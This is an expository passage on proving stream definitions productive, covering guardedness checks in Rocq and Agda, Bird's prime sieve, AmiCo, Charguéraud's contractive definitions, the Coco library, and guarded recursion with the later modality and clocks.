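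Counting gives an exact answer in what Endrullis and colleagues call the pure format, where the rate at which a function consumes and produces elements cannot depend on their values. *Data-Oblivious Stream Productivity* (Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks, 2008) extends the method to flat definitions, in which the rate may depend on the values, but a function's rules may not apply one stream function to the result of another. The paper's example is a function f that outputs three elements when it reads a 0 and one element when it reads a 1. The algorithm assumes the worst case, one element out for each element in, which is enough to show that the stream defined by stream = 0 : f(stream) is productive.

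"Data-Oblivious Stream Productivity" proves that its algorithm is optimal among methods that ignore values, meaning that it accepts every flat definition that any such method can show to be productive. But a filter that removes every 1 outputs nothing in the worst case, so the algorithm can't approve the filter even when its input is the stream of zeros, from which the filter removes nothing.

Both formats also exclude functions that pick out an element of a stream and use it as data. Two definitions from Sijtsma show the reason:

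S = 0 : S(6) : S

T = 0 : T(7) : T.

S(6) means the element of S at position 6, counting from 0. It is a copy of the elements at positions 4, 2 and 0, so it is 0, and S is productive. T(7) is a copy of the elements at positions 5, 3 and 1, but the element at position 1 is a copy of T(7), so T(7) depends on itself and T is not productive. Both definitions deliver elements at the same rate, so counting can't distinguish them. The Collatz stream relies on the same kind of access. If we replace its functions with versions that fit the pure format, the stream stops after two elements, and its productivity no longer depends on the conjecture.

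Instead of deciding productivity for a limited format, a tool can search for a proof and sometimes fail. Zantema and Raffelsieper convert a definition into a termination problem and pass it to existing termination provers. To prove that every expression in a system of definitions is productive, it is enough to show that each one eventually produces its first layer, because the remainder is another expression of the system. Their tool automatically proved productivity for all the productive examples in their paper. The checks in proof assistants, described in later sections, also accept only some productive definitions.

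### Some streams have no acceptable definition

In any total language, some streams have productive definitions but none that the checker accepts, so an author cannot always fix a rejected definition by rewriting it. The diagonal argument that earlier produced a terminating function outside the language also proves this.

Take any checker that always gives an answer and accepts only productive definitions. List the definitions of number streams it accepts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Let d be the stream whose element n is one more than element n of sₙ. Since every sₙ is productive, so is d. But d differs from every stream on the list, so the checker rejects every definition of d.

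The conclusion still holds if programmers can attach their own proofs of productivity. A machine can list all the definitions that come with a valid proof in some fixed formal system. As long as that system proves only true claims, the same construction gives a productive stream that has no such proof. The prime sieve is a better test than d, because people wanted to write it.

### Bird's sieve

Turner popularised a one-line program for the primes that he called the sieve of Eratosthenes. O'Neill (2009), in *The Genuine Sieve of Eratosthenes*, pointed out that it is a different algorithm, because it tests the remaining candidates for divisibility by each prime instead of crossing off multiples. Her paper ends with a faithful version by Richard Bird that uses only lists. Gibbons (2025), in *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, examines that version, which defines the primes and the composite numbers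 in terms of each other:

primes = 2 : (the numbers from 3 upwards, without the composites)

composites = the lists p², p² + p, p² + 2p, … for every prime p, merged in increasing order.

The program needs the 2 at the front because otherwise it would need a composite to find the first prime and a prime to find the first composite. Given the 2, the list for 2 starts at 4, so 4 is the first composite and 3 must be prime. The list for 3 starts at 9, so the program can produce the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9, which makes 5 and 7 prime.

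The program could still get stuck later. Once it has found the primes up to p, it can list the composites up to p². To go further, it needs the square of the next prime. If there were no prime between p and p², it would wait forever, because it could find the next prime only by listing more composites. The program is productive because Bertrand's postulate, a theorem despite its name, guarantees a prime between p and 2p for every prime p.

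Bird included the program in a 2014 textbook and set the proof of its correctness as an exercise. He correctly identified the fact about primes that the proof needs, but his hint for the induction was wrong. He suggested that merging the composites available at one stage with the multiples of the next prime gives the composites available at the next stage. Gibbons shows that this fails at the start. With only the prime 2, the stage contains the single composite 4. The multiples of 3 in the program start with 9 and 12, so merging them with 4 can't give 6 or 8, which the next stage contains. A reader, Francisco Lieberich, had reported the error in 2018.

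Gibbons proves together, by induction on n, that the first n primes are correct and that the composites are correct up to the square of the n-th prime. By Bertrand's postulate, the next prime is smaller than that square, so the composites already available are enough to find it. The new prime's list of multiples then extends the composites up to that prime's square. The program was correct even though an expert's sketch of the proof was wrong. A checker that relied on the author's explanation could therefore go wrong even if the author were competent and honest.

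Proving the prime sieve productive in a total language is difficult because the proof needs number theory. Zantema and Raffelsieper had already judged the sieve's productivity to be beyond fully automatic techniques, because it depends on there being infinitely many primes. Gibbons considers languages whose types can express the theorem. There, the programmer would have to prove Bertrand's postulate, which he calls "decidedly non-trivial", or assume it as an axiom. Turner conjectured in 2004 that, with more practice, programmers would find that they could always write their programs in the directly recursive and corecursive forms that his rules accept. Twenty years later, Gibbons fears that "we are still some way off", though he would be delighted to be proved too pessimistic.

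## Guardedness checks in Rocq, Agda and Isabelle

Rocq and Agda apply a guardedness check to corecursive definitions instead of trying to decide whether they are productive. This syntactic test requires each corecursive call to sit directly under a constructor of the codata being produced. Danielsson traces the idea to Thierry Coquand's 1994 work and calls the check a conservative approximation of productivity. The check needs no help from the programmer, but it rejects many productive definitions, and researchers have proposed several ways around this limitation.

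### The check as an algorithm

According to the Rocq Prover manual, each recursive call must be "protected by at least one constructor, and only by constructors". To simplify slightly, a checker can test this by reading the right-hand side of a definition from the outside in.

1. Begin at the outermost part, in the state "unguarded".
2. At a constructor of the codata type, switch to "guarded" and continue into its arguments.
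3. At a case distinction, such as if–then–else, check each branch separately in the current state.
4. At any other function, look for a self-reference among its arguments, and reject the definition if there is one.
5. At a self-reference, reject the definition if the state is still "unguarded".

The definition s = 0 : s passes because s appears after the constructor. The manual's example from(n) = n : from(n + 1) and the counting server pass for the same reason. The filter fails because it calls itself without any output when the first element lacks the required property, and Rocq's error message points to this call. The filter's other call to itself is fine because it comes after the filter outputs an element.

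The checker rejects s = 0 : tail(s) because s appears inside a call to tail. The rejection is correct. The second element of s is the first element of tail(s), which is the second element of s again, so the program outputs 0 and gets stuck. Every stream that begins with 0 satisfies the equation, so the equation doesn't define a particular stream. A check that required only a constructor somewhere above the self-reference would accept the definition, even though tail removes the element that the constructor supplied.

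If a proof assistant accepted definitions like s = 0 : tail(s), users could prove false statements, which is worse than a program getting stuck. In Rocq, the relation EqSt holds between streams that behave alike, and a proof of it has one part for the heads and one for the tails. Suppose p is defined as a proof that EqSt relates the streams 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 2, …. Its first part is the proof that 0 = 0, and its second part is the second part of p itself, so p has the same form as s. The types fit, because if p relates the two streams, its second part relates their tails. If Rocq accepted p, its second part would relate 0, 0, … to 1, 2, …, and the first part of that would be a proof of 0 = 1.

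### A sound definition that fails

Write map(f, s) for the stream that results from applying f to every element of s. *Coco* uses this definition as its first example of a good one that Rocq rejects:

s₁ = 0 : map(+1, s₁).

The first element of s₁ is 0 and each later element is the one before it plus one, so s₁ is the stream 0, 1, 2, 3, …. But map is not a constructor, so the checker rejects s₁ at step 4, just as it rejects 0 : tail(s). It doesn't examine what map or tail does.

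A checker could not fix this by looking at types, because both functions turn a stream of numbers into a stream of numbers. Knowing a function's results on complete streams is not enough either. Danielsson describes a variant, map₂, that gives the same result as map on any complete stream but reads two elements before it outputs two. The definition s = 0 : map₂(+1, s) gets stuck after 0, because map₂ needs a second element that only map₂ could supply. Whether such a definition is productive depends on how much input the function reads before each output.

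A programmer can avoid the problem by defining s₁ as from(0), which gives the same stream. This works for small examples, but a programmer who later needs the original equation must prove it by coinduction. The same problem arises with servers, which software often wraps in other servers. Suppose plusOne takes a server and returns one that adds 1 to each of its replies. The counting server could then be defined as the server c that replies 1 to its first request and continues as plusOne(c). This definition is productive, but the check rejects it because the reference to c is inside plusOne.

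*Coco* also criticizes the guardedness condition for hindering modularity. The condition is a property of program text that cannot be stated inside Rocq's logic, so a library author cannot prove once that map is safe and let others rely on the lemma.

### Agda's version of the check

In Agda, corecursive definitions on records pass only with an option called `--guardedness`. The Agda manual names sized types, which belong to the next section, as the alternative. In the coinductive records that it recommends, the observation on the left-hand side takes the place of the guarding constructor. The stream that repeats one element forever is

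head(cycle(a)) = a

tail(cycle(a)) = cycle(a).

Agda accepts these two equations. A programmer may also give the record a constructor, but Agda doesn't count it as a guard, so it rejects the single equation cycle(a) = a : cycle(a), which Rocq would accept. Defining s₁ by observations doesn't make it acceptable, because its second equation would be tail(s₁) = map(+1, s₁), with the self-reference still inside map.

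Agda also keeps an older notation in which a special symbol marks the delayed part of a type. The manual advises against it, but the standard library still contains a module for it, *Basic types related to coinduction*, which enables both `--guardedness` and `--safe`.

In one respect, Agda's check is more generous than the five steps above, because it works together with the termination check. The manual's example is a stream processor, a program that at each point either outputs an element or reads one. Its type allows endless outputs but only finitely many reads in a row. A function that runs a processor on a stream has two cases:

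- If the processor outputs an element, the function's call to itself sits under a constructor.
- If the processor reads an element, there is no constructor, but the rest of the processor is a smaller piece of the original.

Agda accepts the function because only finitely many reads can come before the next output. It rejects a processor that only ever reads. *Coinduction in Agda* still judges the productivity checker less expressive than the termination checker for ordinary recursive functions.

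### Turning functions into constructors

Danielsson's remedy is to make map a constructor, since s₁ would then pass the guardedness check. The programmer does this by defining a small language of stream programs and an interpreter for it.

1. Define a type of programs with two constructors. One is x : p, where p is a delayed program, so that a program can go on forever. The other is map(f, p), which can be nested only finitely deep.
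2. Write s₁ as a program, P = 0 : map(+1, P). Here map only builds a description and computes nothing, so the self-reference sits under constructors alone and Agda accepts it.
3. Define a function, step, that finds a program's first element and the program for the rest. For x : p, it returns x and p. For map(f, p), it first applies itself to p, which gives some x and q, and then returns f(x) and map(f, q). It terminates because the maps are nested only finitely deep.
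4. Define the interpreter, run. If step(p) gives x and q, then run(p) = x : run(q), which passes the guardedness check.

The stream is run(P). The first step gives 0 and leaves map(+1, P). The second gives 1 and leaves map(+1, map(+1, P)), and the third gives 2.

Adding tail to the language as well would make the self-referential program tail(0 : …) legal, but step would be impossible to define. To find the first element of tail(p), step would have to apply itself to p, discard the element, and apply itself again to the remaining program. That program is not a smaller piece of p, so nothing ensures that step terminates. Agda catches this failure when it checks the interpreter.

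Danielsson restores tail by recording more in the types. A program's type states whether its current chunk of output already contains an element, and tail may remove an element only from such a chunk. The definition

s₃ = 0 : 1 : tail(s₃),

another of *Coco*'s examples, fits these types, while 0 : tail(s) doesn't, because it would leave a chunk with nothing in it. Larger chunks allow functions that read several elements at a time. Chunks of varying size are enough even for the Thue–Morse definition from the previous section.

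The method applies widely, but Danielsson describes it as manual and "somewhat ad hoc", and its programs can be slow. With his interpreter, the number of additions needed to compute the n-th Fibonacci number grows exponentially with n. A lazy language that runs the original definition directly needs only about n additions, because it stores and reuses each result. Proofs about the stream can also be awkward, since they require reasoning about the interpreter.

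Neither drawback matters much for proofs, because it rarely matters how fast a proof runs and any proof of a property is usually as good as another. Coinductive proofs often fail the guardedness check because they use transitivity, showing that x behaves like z by going through some y. Transitivity is a lemma, not a constructor, so a use of the coinductive hypothesis inside it is unguarded. Danielsson makes transitivity a constructor in a small language of proofs, then shows that every proof in this language can be turned into a genuine one. He used this approach to formalise several stream identities from a paper by Ralf Hinze without difficulty.

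### Parameterized coinduction

A second remedy for proofs, parameterized coinduction, avoids the syntactic check. Chung-Kil Hur and colleagues introduced it in 2013. Correnson, Kuhn and Finkbeiner (2026) describe it as a way to begin a proof without first guessing the whole bisimulation.

For any relation R on streams, let F(R) relate two streams if their heads are equal and R relates their tails. The streams that behave alike are those related by νF, the greatest solution of X = F(X). Parameterized coinduction replaces νF with

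G(H) = the greatest solution of X = F(X ∪ H),

where H holds the pairs that the author has assumed so far. If H is empty, G(H) is just νF. Three rules follow.

- **Init:** to show that νF relates two streams, show that G(∅) relates them.
- **Accumulate:** to show that G(H) relates a pair, the author may first add that pair to H.
- **Step:** to show that G(H) relates a pair, show that the heads are equal and that the pair of tails is in H or in G(H).

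The streams z = 0 : z, p = 0 : q and q = 0 : p all consist of zeros. To prove by ordinary coinduction that z and p behave alike, the person writing the proof has to see in advance that the relation must contain both (z, p) and (z, q). A relation containing only (z, p) is not a bisimulation.

With the new rules, the author starts from G(∅) and adds (z, p) to H. The step rule compares the heads, which are both 0, and leaves the pair (z, q). This pair is not in H, so the author applies the step rule again. The heads are again 0, and the remaining pair is (z, p), which is in H. This completes the proof without the author having to guess (z, q).

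The user cannot use (z, p) immediately after adding it to H, because only the step rule gives access to H. Without this restriction, a user could prove any statement by assuming it. The restriction does the job of the guardedness check, but it is part of the statement that the user proves, so lemmas can include it and users can prove parts of an argument separately and combine them. Correnson and colleagues build rules of this kind in Rocq for comparing automata.

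Rocq's package index (2026) lists a library of examples for the "companion", another way to strengthen coinduction for proofs. Lean Together's *Coinductive predicates in Lean* (2026) reports that Lean has also gained coinductive predicates, built from lattice theory without changes to its kernel.

All these tools prove facts about objects that already exist, so they don't define s₁. *Coco* reports that tools for coinductive proofs have overcome the limits of the guardedness check, but that there has been less progress on corecursive definitions of data.

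### Friends in Isabelle

Isabelle is a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. Danielsson notes that guarded corecursion is not a primitive feature of Isabelle, so tools have to provide it. Jasmin Blanchette and colleagues presented one such tool, AmiCo, in 2017. It relies on a list of functions called "friends".

According to *Coco*, a friend is roughly a function that outputs n elements whenever it consumes n elements. For example, map(+1, …) is a friend, but tail is not, because it must read two elements before it can output one. A friend never uses up the element that a constructor supplied, so AmiCo allows friends between the constructor and the self-reference. It confirms by syntactic analysis that map(+1, …) is a friend, and then accepts s₁.

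It also accepts

s₂ = 0 : map(+1, map(+1, s₂)),

the stream 0, 2, 4, …, without further work. The information about map belongs to map and not to s₁, so every later definition can use it. For an author who writes many definitions with the same few functions, this is a large advantage over Danielsson's interpreters.

AmiCo cannot accept s₃ = 0 : 1 : tail(s₃). The definition is productive, since it puts two elements in front and tail removes only one, and its value is 0, 1, 1, 1, …. But AmiCo records only whether a function preserves the guard, not how many elements it removes, so it cannot subtract the one element that tail removes from the two that the constructors add. A user can define ones = 1 : ones and then s₃ = 0 : ones, which AmiCo accepts, but has to prove the original equation separately.

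### Contractive definitions

Arthur Charguéraud's method, published in 2010, replaces the syntactic test with a mathematical condition that the author proves. Every definition of a stream has a generating function, which is the right-hand side with a variable in place of the self-reference. For s₁ it is

F(x) = 0 : map(+1, x),

and s₁ is the stream with F(s₁) = s₁.

Two streams agree up to i if their first i elements are the same. F is contractive if, for every i, F(x) and F(y) agree up to i whenever x and y agree up to every j smaller than i. In other words, the first i elements of the output depend on fewer than i elements of the input. A contractive F has exactly one fixed point. For s₁, this is because F(x) begins with 0 for any stream x, F(F(x)) begins with 0, 1, and each further application of F determines one more element.

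For s₁, if x and y agree up to i − 1, so do map(+1, x) and map(+1, y), and putting 0 in front gives two streams that agree up to i. For s₃, the tails of x and y agree up to i − 2, and adding the two constructors gives streams that agree up to i. The condition fails for 0 : tail(x). The streams 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, … agree up to 1, but the function leaves both unchanged, so the results don't agree up to 2.

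According to *Coco*, this method can in theory handle any corecursive definition if the programmer chooses a suitable notion of agreement and proves the condition. For the prime sieve, the programmer would still have to prove the fact about primes on which its productivity depends. Each definition also needs its own proof. A proof for s₁ doesn't carry over to s₂, although s₂ only applies the same function once more, and the proofs get longer as the definitions combine more functions.

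### Coco and its levels

*Coco* (POPL, January 2026) describes a Rocq library of the same name, meant to combine AmiCo's reuse with Charguéraud's coverage. The natural first idea is to simplify the previous section's counting. A constructor counts +1, map 0 and tail −1, and a definition is acceptable if the sum is at least 1. The sum is 1 for s₁, 1 for s₂ and 2 − 1 = 1 for s₃.

Two similar definitions show that addition is not enough:

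s₄ = head(s₄) : 1 : tail(s₄)

s₅ = 0 : head(s₅) : tail(s₅).

The first element of s₄ is defined as itself, so s₄ never produces anything. The first element of s₅ is 0, the second is a copy of the first, and every later element is a copy of the one before it, so s₅ is the stream of zeros. Both definitions contain two constructors, one use of head and one use of tail. A checker that adds up numbers assigned to these operations gets the same total for both definitions, whatever number it assigns to head, so it must accept both or reject both.

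Addition fails because a single number for the constructor can't represent when each of its two arguments is needed. To know the first n elements of x : s, one needs x at once but only the first n − 1 elements of s, so s may come one step later.

*Coco* therefore measures agreement differently for different types. For streams, the level is a number n, and two streams agree up to n if their first n elements are the same. For plain numbers there are only two levels, "equal" and "no requirement". A pair has a pair of levels. The productivity of a function is then a relation, which lists, for each level of output, the levels of input that determine it:

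- To know head(s), one needs the first element of s.
- To know the first n elements of tail(s), for n above 0, one needs the first n + 1 elements of s.
- To know the first n elements of x : s, for n above 0, one needs x and the first n − 1 elements of s.

Combining functions also combines these relations. For example, the generating function of s₅ is 0 : head(x) : tail(x). Its first element is the constant 0, which requires nothing from x. For n ≥ 2, its first n elements also include the first n − 1 elements of head(x) : tail(x), which are head(x) and the first n − 2 elements of tail(x). Computing head(x) requires one element of x, and if n > 2, computing the elements of tail(x) requires the first n − 1 elements of x.

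For s₄ the generating function is head(x) : 1 : tail(x). Even the first element requires one element of x, head(x). From then on, the count is the same as for s₅.

| Elements wanted from the right-hand side | Elements of x needed for s₄ | Elements of x needed for s₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| n, above 3 | n − 1 | n − 1 |

*Coco*'s theorem guarantees a unique solution if the first n elements of the right-hand side always depend on fewer than n elements of x. The definition of s₅ satisfies this condition in every row, but that of s₄ violates it in the first row, where computing one element of the right-hand side requires one element of x. The library turns the condition into an inequality and passes it to an arithmetic solver that comes with Rocq. The solver proves the inequality for s₅ and fails for s₄.

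The library still needs a proof that map counts as 0. Because map is itself corecursive, its equation contains map, so calculating its productivity from that equation would require already knowing the answer. *Coco* instead uses induction on levels, assuming that the first n elements of map's output need only the first n elements of its input and proving the same for n + 1. The user has to state the expected productivity, which the library then proves automatically in the paper's examples. Afterwards, s₁, s₂ and any other definition can use the result.

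Since productivity is now an ordinary property inside Rocq's logic, users can also reason about unspecified functions. One example in *Coco* defines a function that outputs a fixed finite list and continues with f(x), where f is any function on streams whose output lags behind its input by fewer elements than the list contains. Rocq's built-in check can't express such a condition, and *Coco* describes the ability to do so as an advantage over AmiCo too.

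The theorem also covers definitions that don't add an element in every round. For example, two streams that refer to each other may add one only every second round, and the library's tactics automatically handle the paper's example of such a pair. Even the filter can be defined this way, but this requires a manual proof.

### Coverage, effort and trust

None of these methods accepts s₄. On the productive examples they differ as follows.

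| Method | s₁ and s₂ | s₃ and s₅ | Author's work for a new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq's built-in check | rejects | rejects | none |
| AmiCo | accepts | rejects | none, once the functions are friends |
| Charguéraud's method | accepts | accepts | a new proof each time |
| Coco | accepts | accepts | a translation into the library's building blocks |

These examples are small, and s₃ and s₅ have simpler definitions that any of the methods would accept. A program by Geraint Jones and Jeremy Gibbons that labels the nodes of a tree level by level is a better test of coverage. It takes the labels for each level partly from its own result. Agda rejects it, so Danielsson needed a language that covers trees, streams and pairs together. The AmiCo version in the paper splits the central function in two, whereas Coco defines that function directly once the user has stated its expected productivity.

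Coco needs far more boilerplate around each definition than AmiCo. The published example for s₁ gives the right-hand side twice, once in ordinary notation and once as a combination of building blocks, and wraps both in modules that Rocq compares. *Coco* attributes the extra code to writing the library in Rocq's tactic language instead of as a plugin. AmiCo is also easier to use for functions that mix recursion with corecursion, because it requires only a termination proof of the recursive part. *Coco* lists automatic translation into the building blocks as future work.

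The methods also differ in what their users must trust. The built-in checks of Rocq and Agda are part of the software that decides what counts as a proof, so a fault there could let through something like the proof of 0 = 1 above. Danielsson warned in 2010 that Agda had neither a formalised theory nor a verified type checker, and that readers should treat words such as "total" with some scepticism. AmiCo and Coco are safer additions because Isabelle's kernel checks every definition that AmiCo constructs, and Coco is a library that leaves Rocq's kernel unchanged. The kernel still checks the proofs that Coco's tactics produce, so a mistake in the tactics would probably just make a good definition fail.

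Coco requires several axioms. One states that codata with the same behaviour are equal, and another that functions with the same results are equal. A strong form of the law of excluded middle lets a definition branch on whether a statement is true, even if no algorithm can decide it. A choice axiom turns a proof that each input has exactly one suitable output into a function. Definitions that add elements more slowly can need a further axiom, which produces an object from a proof that one exists.

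These axioms are standard in mathematics, but a definition that depends on them can get stuck when Rocq evaluates it. The published example marks s₁ as opaque, so that Rocq doesn't normally unfold it, and uses the proven equation s₁ = 0 : map(+1, s₁) to prove theorems about the stream. But a gatekeeper needs a program it can run, and a proof that a unique stream satisfies an equation doesn't by itself provide one.

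## Guarded recursion and sized types

A guardedness check examines one definition at a time, without accounting for what functions such as map and tail do. Types can record this information. If the type of map specifies how much input map needs for each output, a checker can use that in every definition that calls map, without reading map's code.

This helps most when there is no code to read. Atkey and McBride (2013), in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, give the example of a function that merges two streams by means of another function f, which the caller supplies:

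merge(f, s, t) = f(head(s), head(t), merge(f, tail(s), tail(t))).

The right-hand side contains no constructor, so a guardedness check rejects it. This is right if f returns its third argument, because merge then calls itself forever. But if f puts the sum of its first two arguments in front of the third, merge is productive. Atkey and McBride considered letting f return instructions for merge to carry out, as in Danielsson's method, but thought it impractical to cover every harmless f with one type of instructions. Instead, they recorded in f's type that f may use its third argument only one step later.

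### The later modality

This approach is called guarded recursion, and it goes back to Nakano (2000), in *A Modality for Recursion*. Nakano was looking for a logic that could handle formulas that refer to themselves, which ordinarily lead to Russell's paradox. The solution was a new type former, now usually written ▷ and called "later". The type ▷A reads as "an A available at the next step". Most later work uses three rules:

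- If t has type A, then next(t) has type ▷A. A value that exists now will still exist at the next step.
- If f has type ▷(A → B) and t has type ▷A, then f ⊛ t has type ▷B. A function and an argument that both arrive at the next step give a result at the next step.
- If f has type ▷A → A, then fix(f) has type A, and fix(f) = f(next(fix(f))).

Nakano's system had no next or ⊛ and used subtyping to similar effect. Atkey and McBride preferred explicit operations because they are easier to add to a language like Haskell.

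The third rule provides recursion. Here f is the right-hand side of a recursive definition, and its input is the definition's reference to itself. In an ordinary language, fix has the type (A → A) → A. That type would make a proof assistant inconsistent, because the identity function has type A → A for every A, and applying fix to it would produce a member of every type, including a proof of every false statement. Nakano's type rules out this function, because given a ▷A it returns a ▷A, and fix needs a function that returns an A.

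The rules provide no general way to turn a ▷A into an A, or a ▷▷A, which is available in two steps, into a ▷A.

### Typing map and the natural numbers

Under these rules, the type of streams becomes

GStream = Number × ▷GStream.

In a guarded stream, or GStream, the first element is available now and the rest one step later. So if s is a guarded stream, head(s) has type Number and tail(s) has type ▷GStream. To build the stream x : t, a program needs a number x and a t of type ▷GStream.

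The function map puts f(head(s)) in front of a call to itself on tail(s). Write m for the self-reference.

| Expression | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| m | ▷(GStream → GStream) | self-reference under fix |
| s | GStream | the input |
| f(head(s)) | Number | f turns numbers into numbers |
| tail(s) | ▷GStream | the rest arrives one step later |
| m ⊛ tail(s) | ▷GStream | rule for ⊛ |
| f(head(s)) : (m ⊛ tail(s)) | GStream | a number and a ▷GStream make a stream |

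The definition therefore takes an m of type ▷(GStream → GStream) and returns a function of type GStream → GStream. This is the form fix requires, so map(f) has type GStream → GStream.

The stream s₁ = 0 : map(+1, s₁), which Rocq's check rejects, now passes in five lines.

| Expression | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| s | ▷GStream | self-reference under fix |
| map(+1) | GStream → GStream | the derivation above |
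| next(map(+1)) | ▷(GStream → GStream) | rule for next |
| next(map(+1)) ⊛ s | ▷GStream | rule for ⊛ |
| 0 : (next(map(+1)) ⊛ s) | GStream | a number and a ▷GStream make a stream |

The second derivation uses nothing about map except its type, so a library author can check map once and every later definition can rely on the result.

The counting server that wraps itself, which replies 1 to its first request and continues as plusOne(c), passes in the same way. Servers have the type

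GServer = Request → Reply × ▷GServer,

and plusOne has type GServer → GServer. So next(plusOne) ⊛ c has type ▷GServer, as a continuation must.

### Where the typing fails

In the definition s = tail(s), the self-reference s has type ▷GStream, but tail needs a GStream. The programmer can postpone the call by writing next(tail) ⊛ s. Since tail returns a ▷GStream, the result has type ▷▷GStream, but fix needs a GStream. The result is available two steps too late, and no rule removes the delay.

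Each constructor in front of the self-reference allows one step of delay. The next table applies this to definitions from the previous section.

| Definition | Critical part and its type | Type needed there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = tail(s) | tail(s), ▷▷GStream | GStream | rejected |
| s = 0 : tail(s) | tail(s), ▷▷GStream | ▷GStream | rejected |
| s₃ = 0 : 1 : tail(s₃) | tail(s₃), ▷▷GStream | ▷▷GStream | accepted |
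| s₄ = head(s₄) : 1 : tail(s₄) | head(s₄), ▷Number | Number | rejected |
| s₅ = 0 : head(s₅) : tail(s₅) | head(s₅), ▷Number | ▷Number | accepted |

All five results are correct.

In merge, the function f has the type Number → Number → ▷GStream → GStream. The type checker rejects an f that returns its third argument, because that argument is a ▷GStream and not a GStream. It accepts the f that puts a sum in front of that argument, and it accepts merge itself without examining the caller's f.

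The altered counting server, which on its fourth request starts a search that can never succeed, also fails to type-check. A search that hasn't found its number yet must call itself again. Under fix, that call has type ▷Number, but the server must return a Number now. For the same reason, the usual definition of the filter has no type in this system.

Sometimes the programmer has to choose an informative type. The function interleave, for example, needs its second argument only one step later, so Clouston and colleagues give it the type GStream → ▷GStream → GStream. The type checker then accepts the paper-folding stream interleave(toggle, paperfolds) and rejects the version with the arguments swapped. With the type GStream → GStream → GStream, which is also correct, it would reject both.

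### Causal functions and servers

Every function of type GStream → GStream is causal, meaning that the first n elements of its output depend only on the first n elements of its input. Bizjak and Møgelberg (2018), in *Denotational semantics for guarded dependent type theory*, call causality crucial because it is how the types encode productivity.

But some harmless functions aren't causal. For example, the function `even` returns the third input as its second output. Its recursive call works on `tail(tail(s))`, which arrives after two steps, but the constructor needs the rest of the output after one. Clouston and colleagues give another example, a function that returns the diagonal of a stream of streams: the first element of the first stream, the second element of the second stream, and so on. To reach the second element of the second stream, a program has to wait one step for that stream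 and another for the element, but it must produce the result after one step.

A server must be causal anyway, because it can't use requests that nobody has sent yet. With guarded streams on both sides, the second request has type ▷Request when the first reply is due, so a server can't read two requests before it replies. This rules out the deadlocking server that Turner's rule allows. The types don't limit the server's memory, since the n-th reply may depend on all of the first n requests. Bounding that memory requires further modalities.

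The restriction is too strict for ordinary programs. Atkey and McBride's main example is take(n, s), which collects the first n elements of a stream into a finite list. After the first element, the function has to call itself on tail(s), which isn't available until the next step, but a finite list must be complete at once. Under this restriction, a program could build a guarded stream but never return its first ten elements as a list.

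### Clocks

Atkey and McBride's solution was to distinguish a stream under construction from a finished one. They attach a clock k to each ▷ and each guarded type:

GStreamᵏ = Number × ▷ᵏGStreamᵏ.

A clock is a sequence of time steps, which one can picture as a counter running down to zero. A GStreamᵏ is a stream that a program is building on clock k. A finished stream is one that exists on every clock:

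Stream = ∀k. GStreamᵏ.

For any number of elements, some clock starts with enough steps to produce them. A new operation, force, turns a value of type ∀k. ▷ᵏA into one of type ∀k. A. If a value is one step away on every clock, the program can choose a clock with at least one step left and let that step pass.

With force, the tail of a finished stream is again a finished stream, so take passes the type checker. So does even, if its input is finished:

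even(s) = head(s) : (e ⊛ next(tail(tail(s)))).

Here `s` and `tail(tail(s))` both have type Stream. The self-reference `e` has type ▷ᵏ(Stream → GStreamᵏ), so the recursive call has type ▷ᵏGStreamᵏ, as the constructor requires. The definition works for any k, so `even` has type Stream → Stream.

Using force cannot make s = tail(s) acceptable, because force needs a value on every clock and the self-reference in that definition lives on one particular clock. The rules let a program generalise over a clock k only if nothing it uses depends on k, but the self-reference depends on k. For the same reason, the checker rejects J = 0 : 1 : even(J), which gets stuck after four elements, because even needs a finished stream and J is still being defined.

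Clocks also let types distinguish functions that give the same results on complete streams. For a given f, the usual map has type GStreamᵏ → GStreamᵏ. The variant map₂, which reads two elements before it outputs two, has type Stream → Stream. So the checker accepts s = 0 : map(+1, s) and rejects s = 0 : map₂(+1, s), which gets stuck.

The finished streams are the codata of the earlier sections. Bizjak and Møgelberg show that they satisfy the equation Stream = Number × Stream in a few steps:

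1. By definition, Stream is ∀k. (Number × ▷ᵏGStreamᵏ).
2. A pair that exists on every clock is a pair of things that exist on every clock, so this is (∀k. Number) × (∀k. ▷ᵏGStreamᵏ).
3. Numbers don't depend on a clock, so ∀k. Number is just Number. This principle is called clock irrelevance.
4. By force, ∀k. ▷ᵏGStreamᵏ is ∀k. GStreamᵏ, which is Stream.

Extending clocks from simple types to the dependent types of proof assistants took several years. Atkey and McBride did not allow a program to identify two clocks inside a type. Palombi and Sterling (2022), in *Classifying Topoi in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory*, report that a first attempt at dependent types in 2014 failed because of this restriction. Bizjak and Møgelberg dropped it the following year, but their first model didn't justify clock irrelevance. They fixed this in their 2018 paper, and Robert Harper and Sterling independently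 solved the same problem in another way.

### A model made of finite approximations

The rules for fix are sound because guarded types have a simple mathematical model. *Programming and Reasoning with Guarded Recursion for Coinductive Types* (Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues, 2015) interprets each type A as a sequence of sets A₁, A₂, A₃, …, where Aₙ contains what a program can observe about a member of A in n steps. A restriction function from each Aₙ₊₁ to Aₙ discards what the last step revealed. For guarded streams, GStreamₙ is the set of sequences of n numbers, and restriction drops the last number.

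The type ▷A is the sequence for A delayed by one step. Its first set has a single element, ⋆, which carries no information, and (▷A)ₙ₊₁ is Aₙ. The equation for guarded streams then holds at every level, since n + 1 numbers consist of one number followed by n numbers.

A function from A to B consists of a function fₙ from Aₙ to Bₙ for each n, such that restricting an input and then applying fₙ gives the same result as applying fₙ₊₁ and then restricting. For streams, this condition is equivalent to causality.

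Now take f of type ▷A → A. Because of the delay, f₁ goes from {⋆} to A₁, and fₙ₊₁ goes from Aₙ to Aₙ₊₁. Define

a₁ = f₁(⋆), a₂ = f₂(a₁), a₃ = f₃(a₂), and so on.

For s₁, where f(s) = 0 : map(+1, s), this gives (0), then (0, 1), then (0, 1, 2).

Each of these approximations restricts to the previous one. By consistency, a₂ = f₂(a₁) restricts to f₁(⋆), which is a₁. If aₙ restricts to aₙ₋₁, then aₙ₊₁ = fₙ₊₁(aₙ) restricts to fₙ(aₙ₋₁), which is aₙ. So the sequence is a member of A and a fixed point of f.

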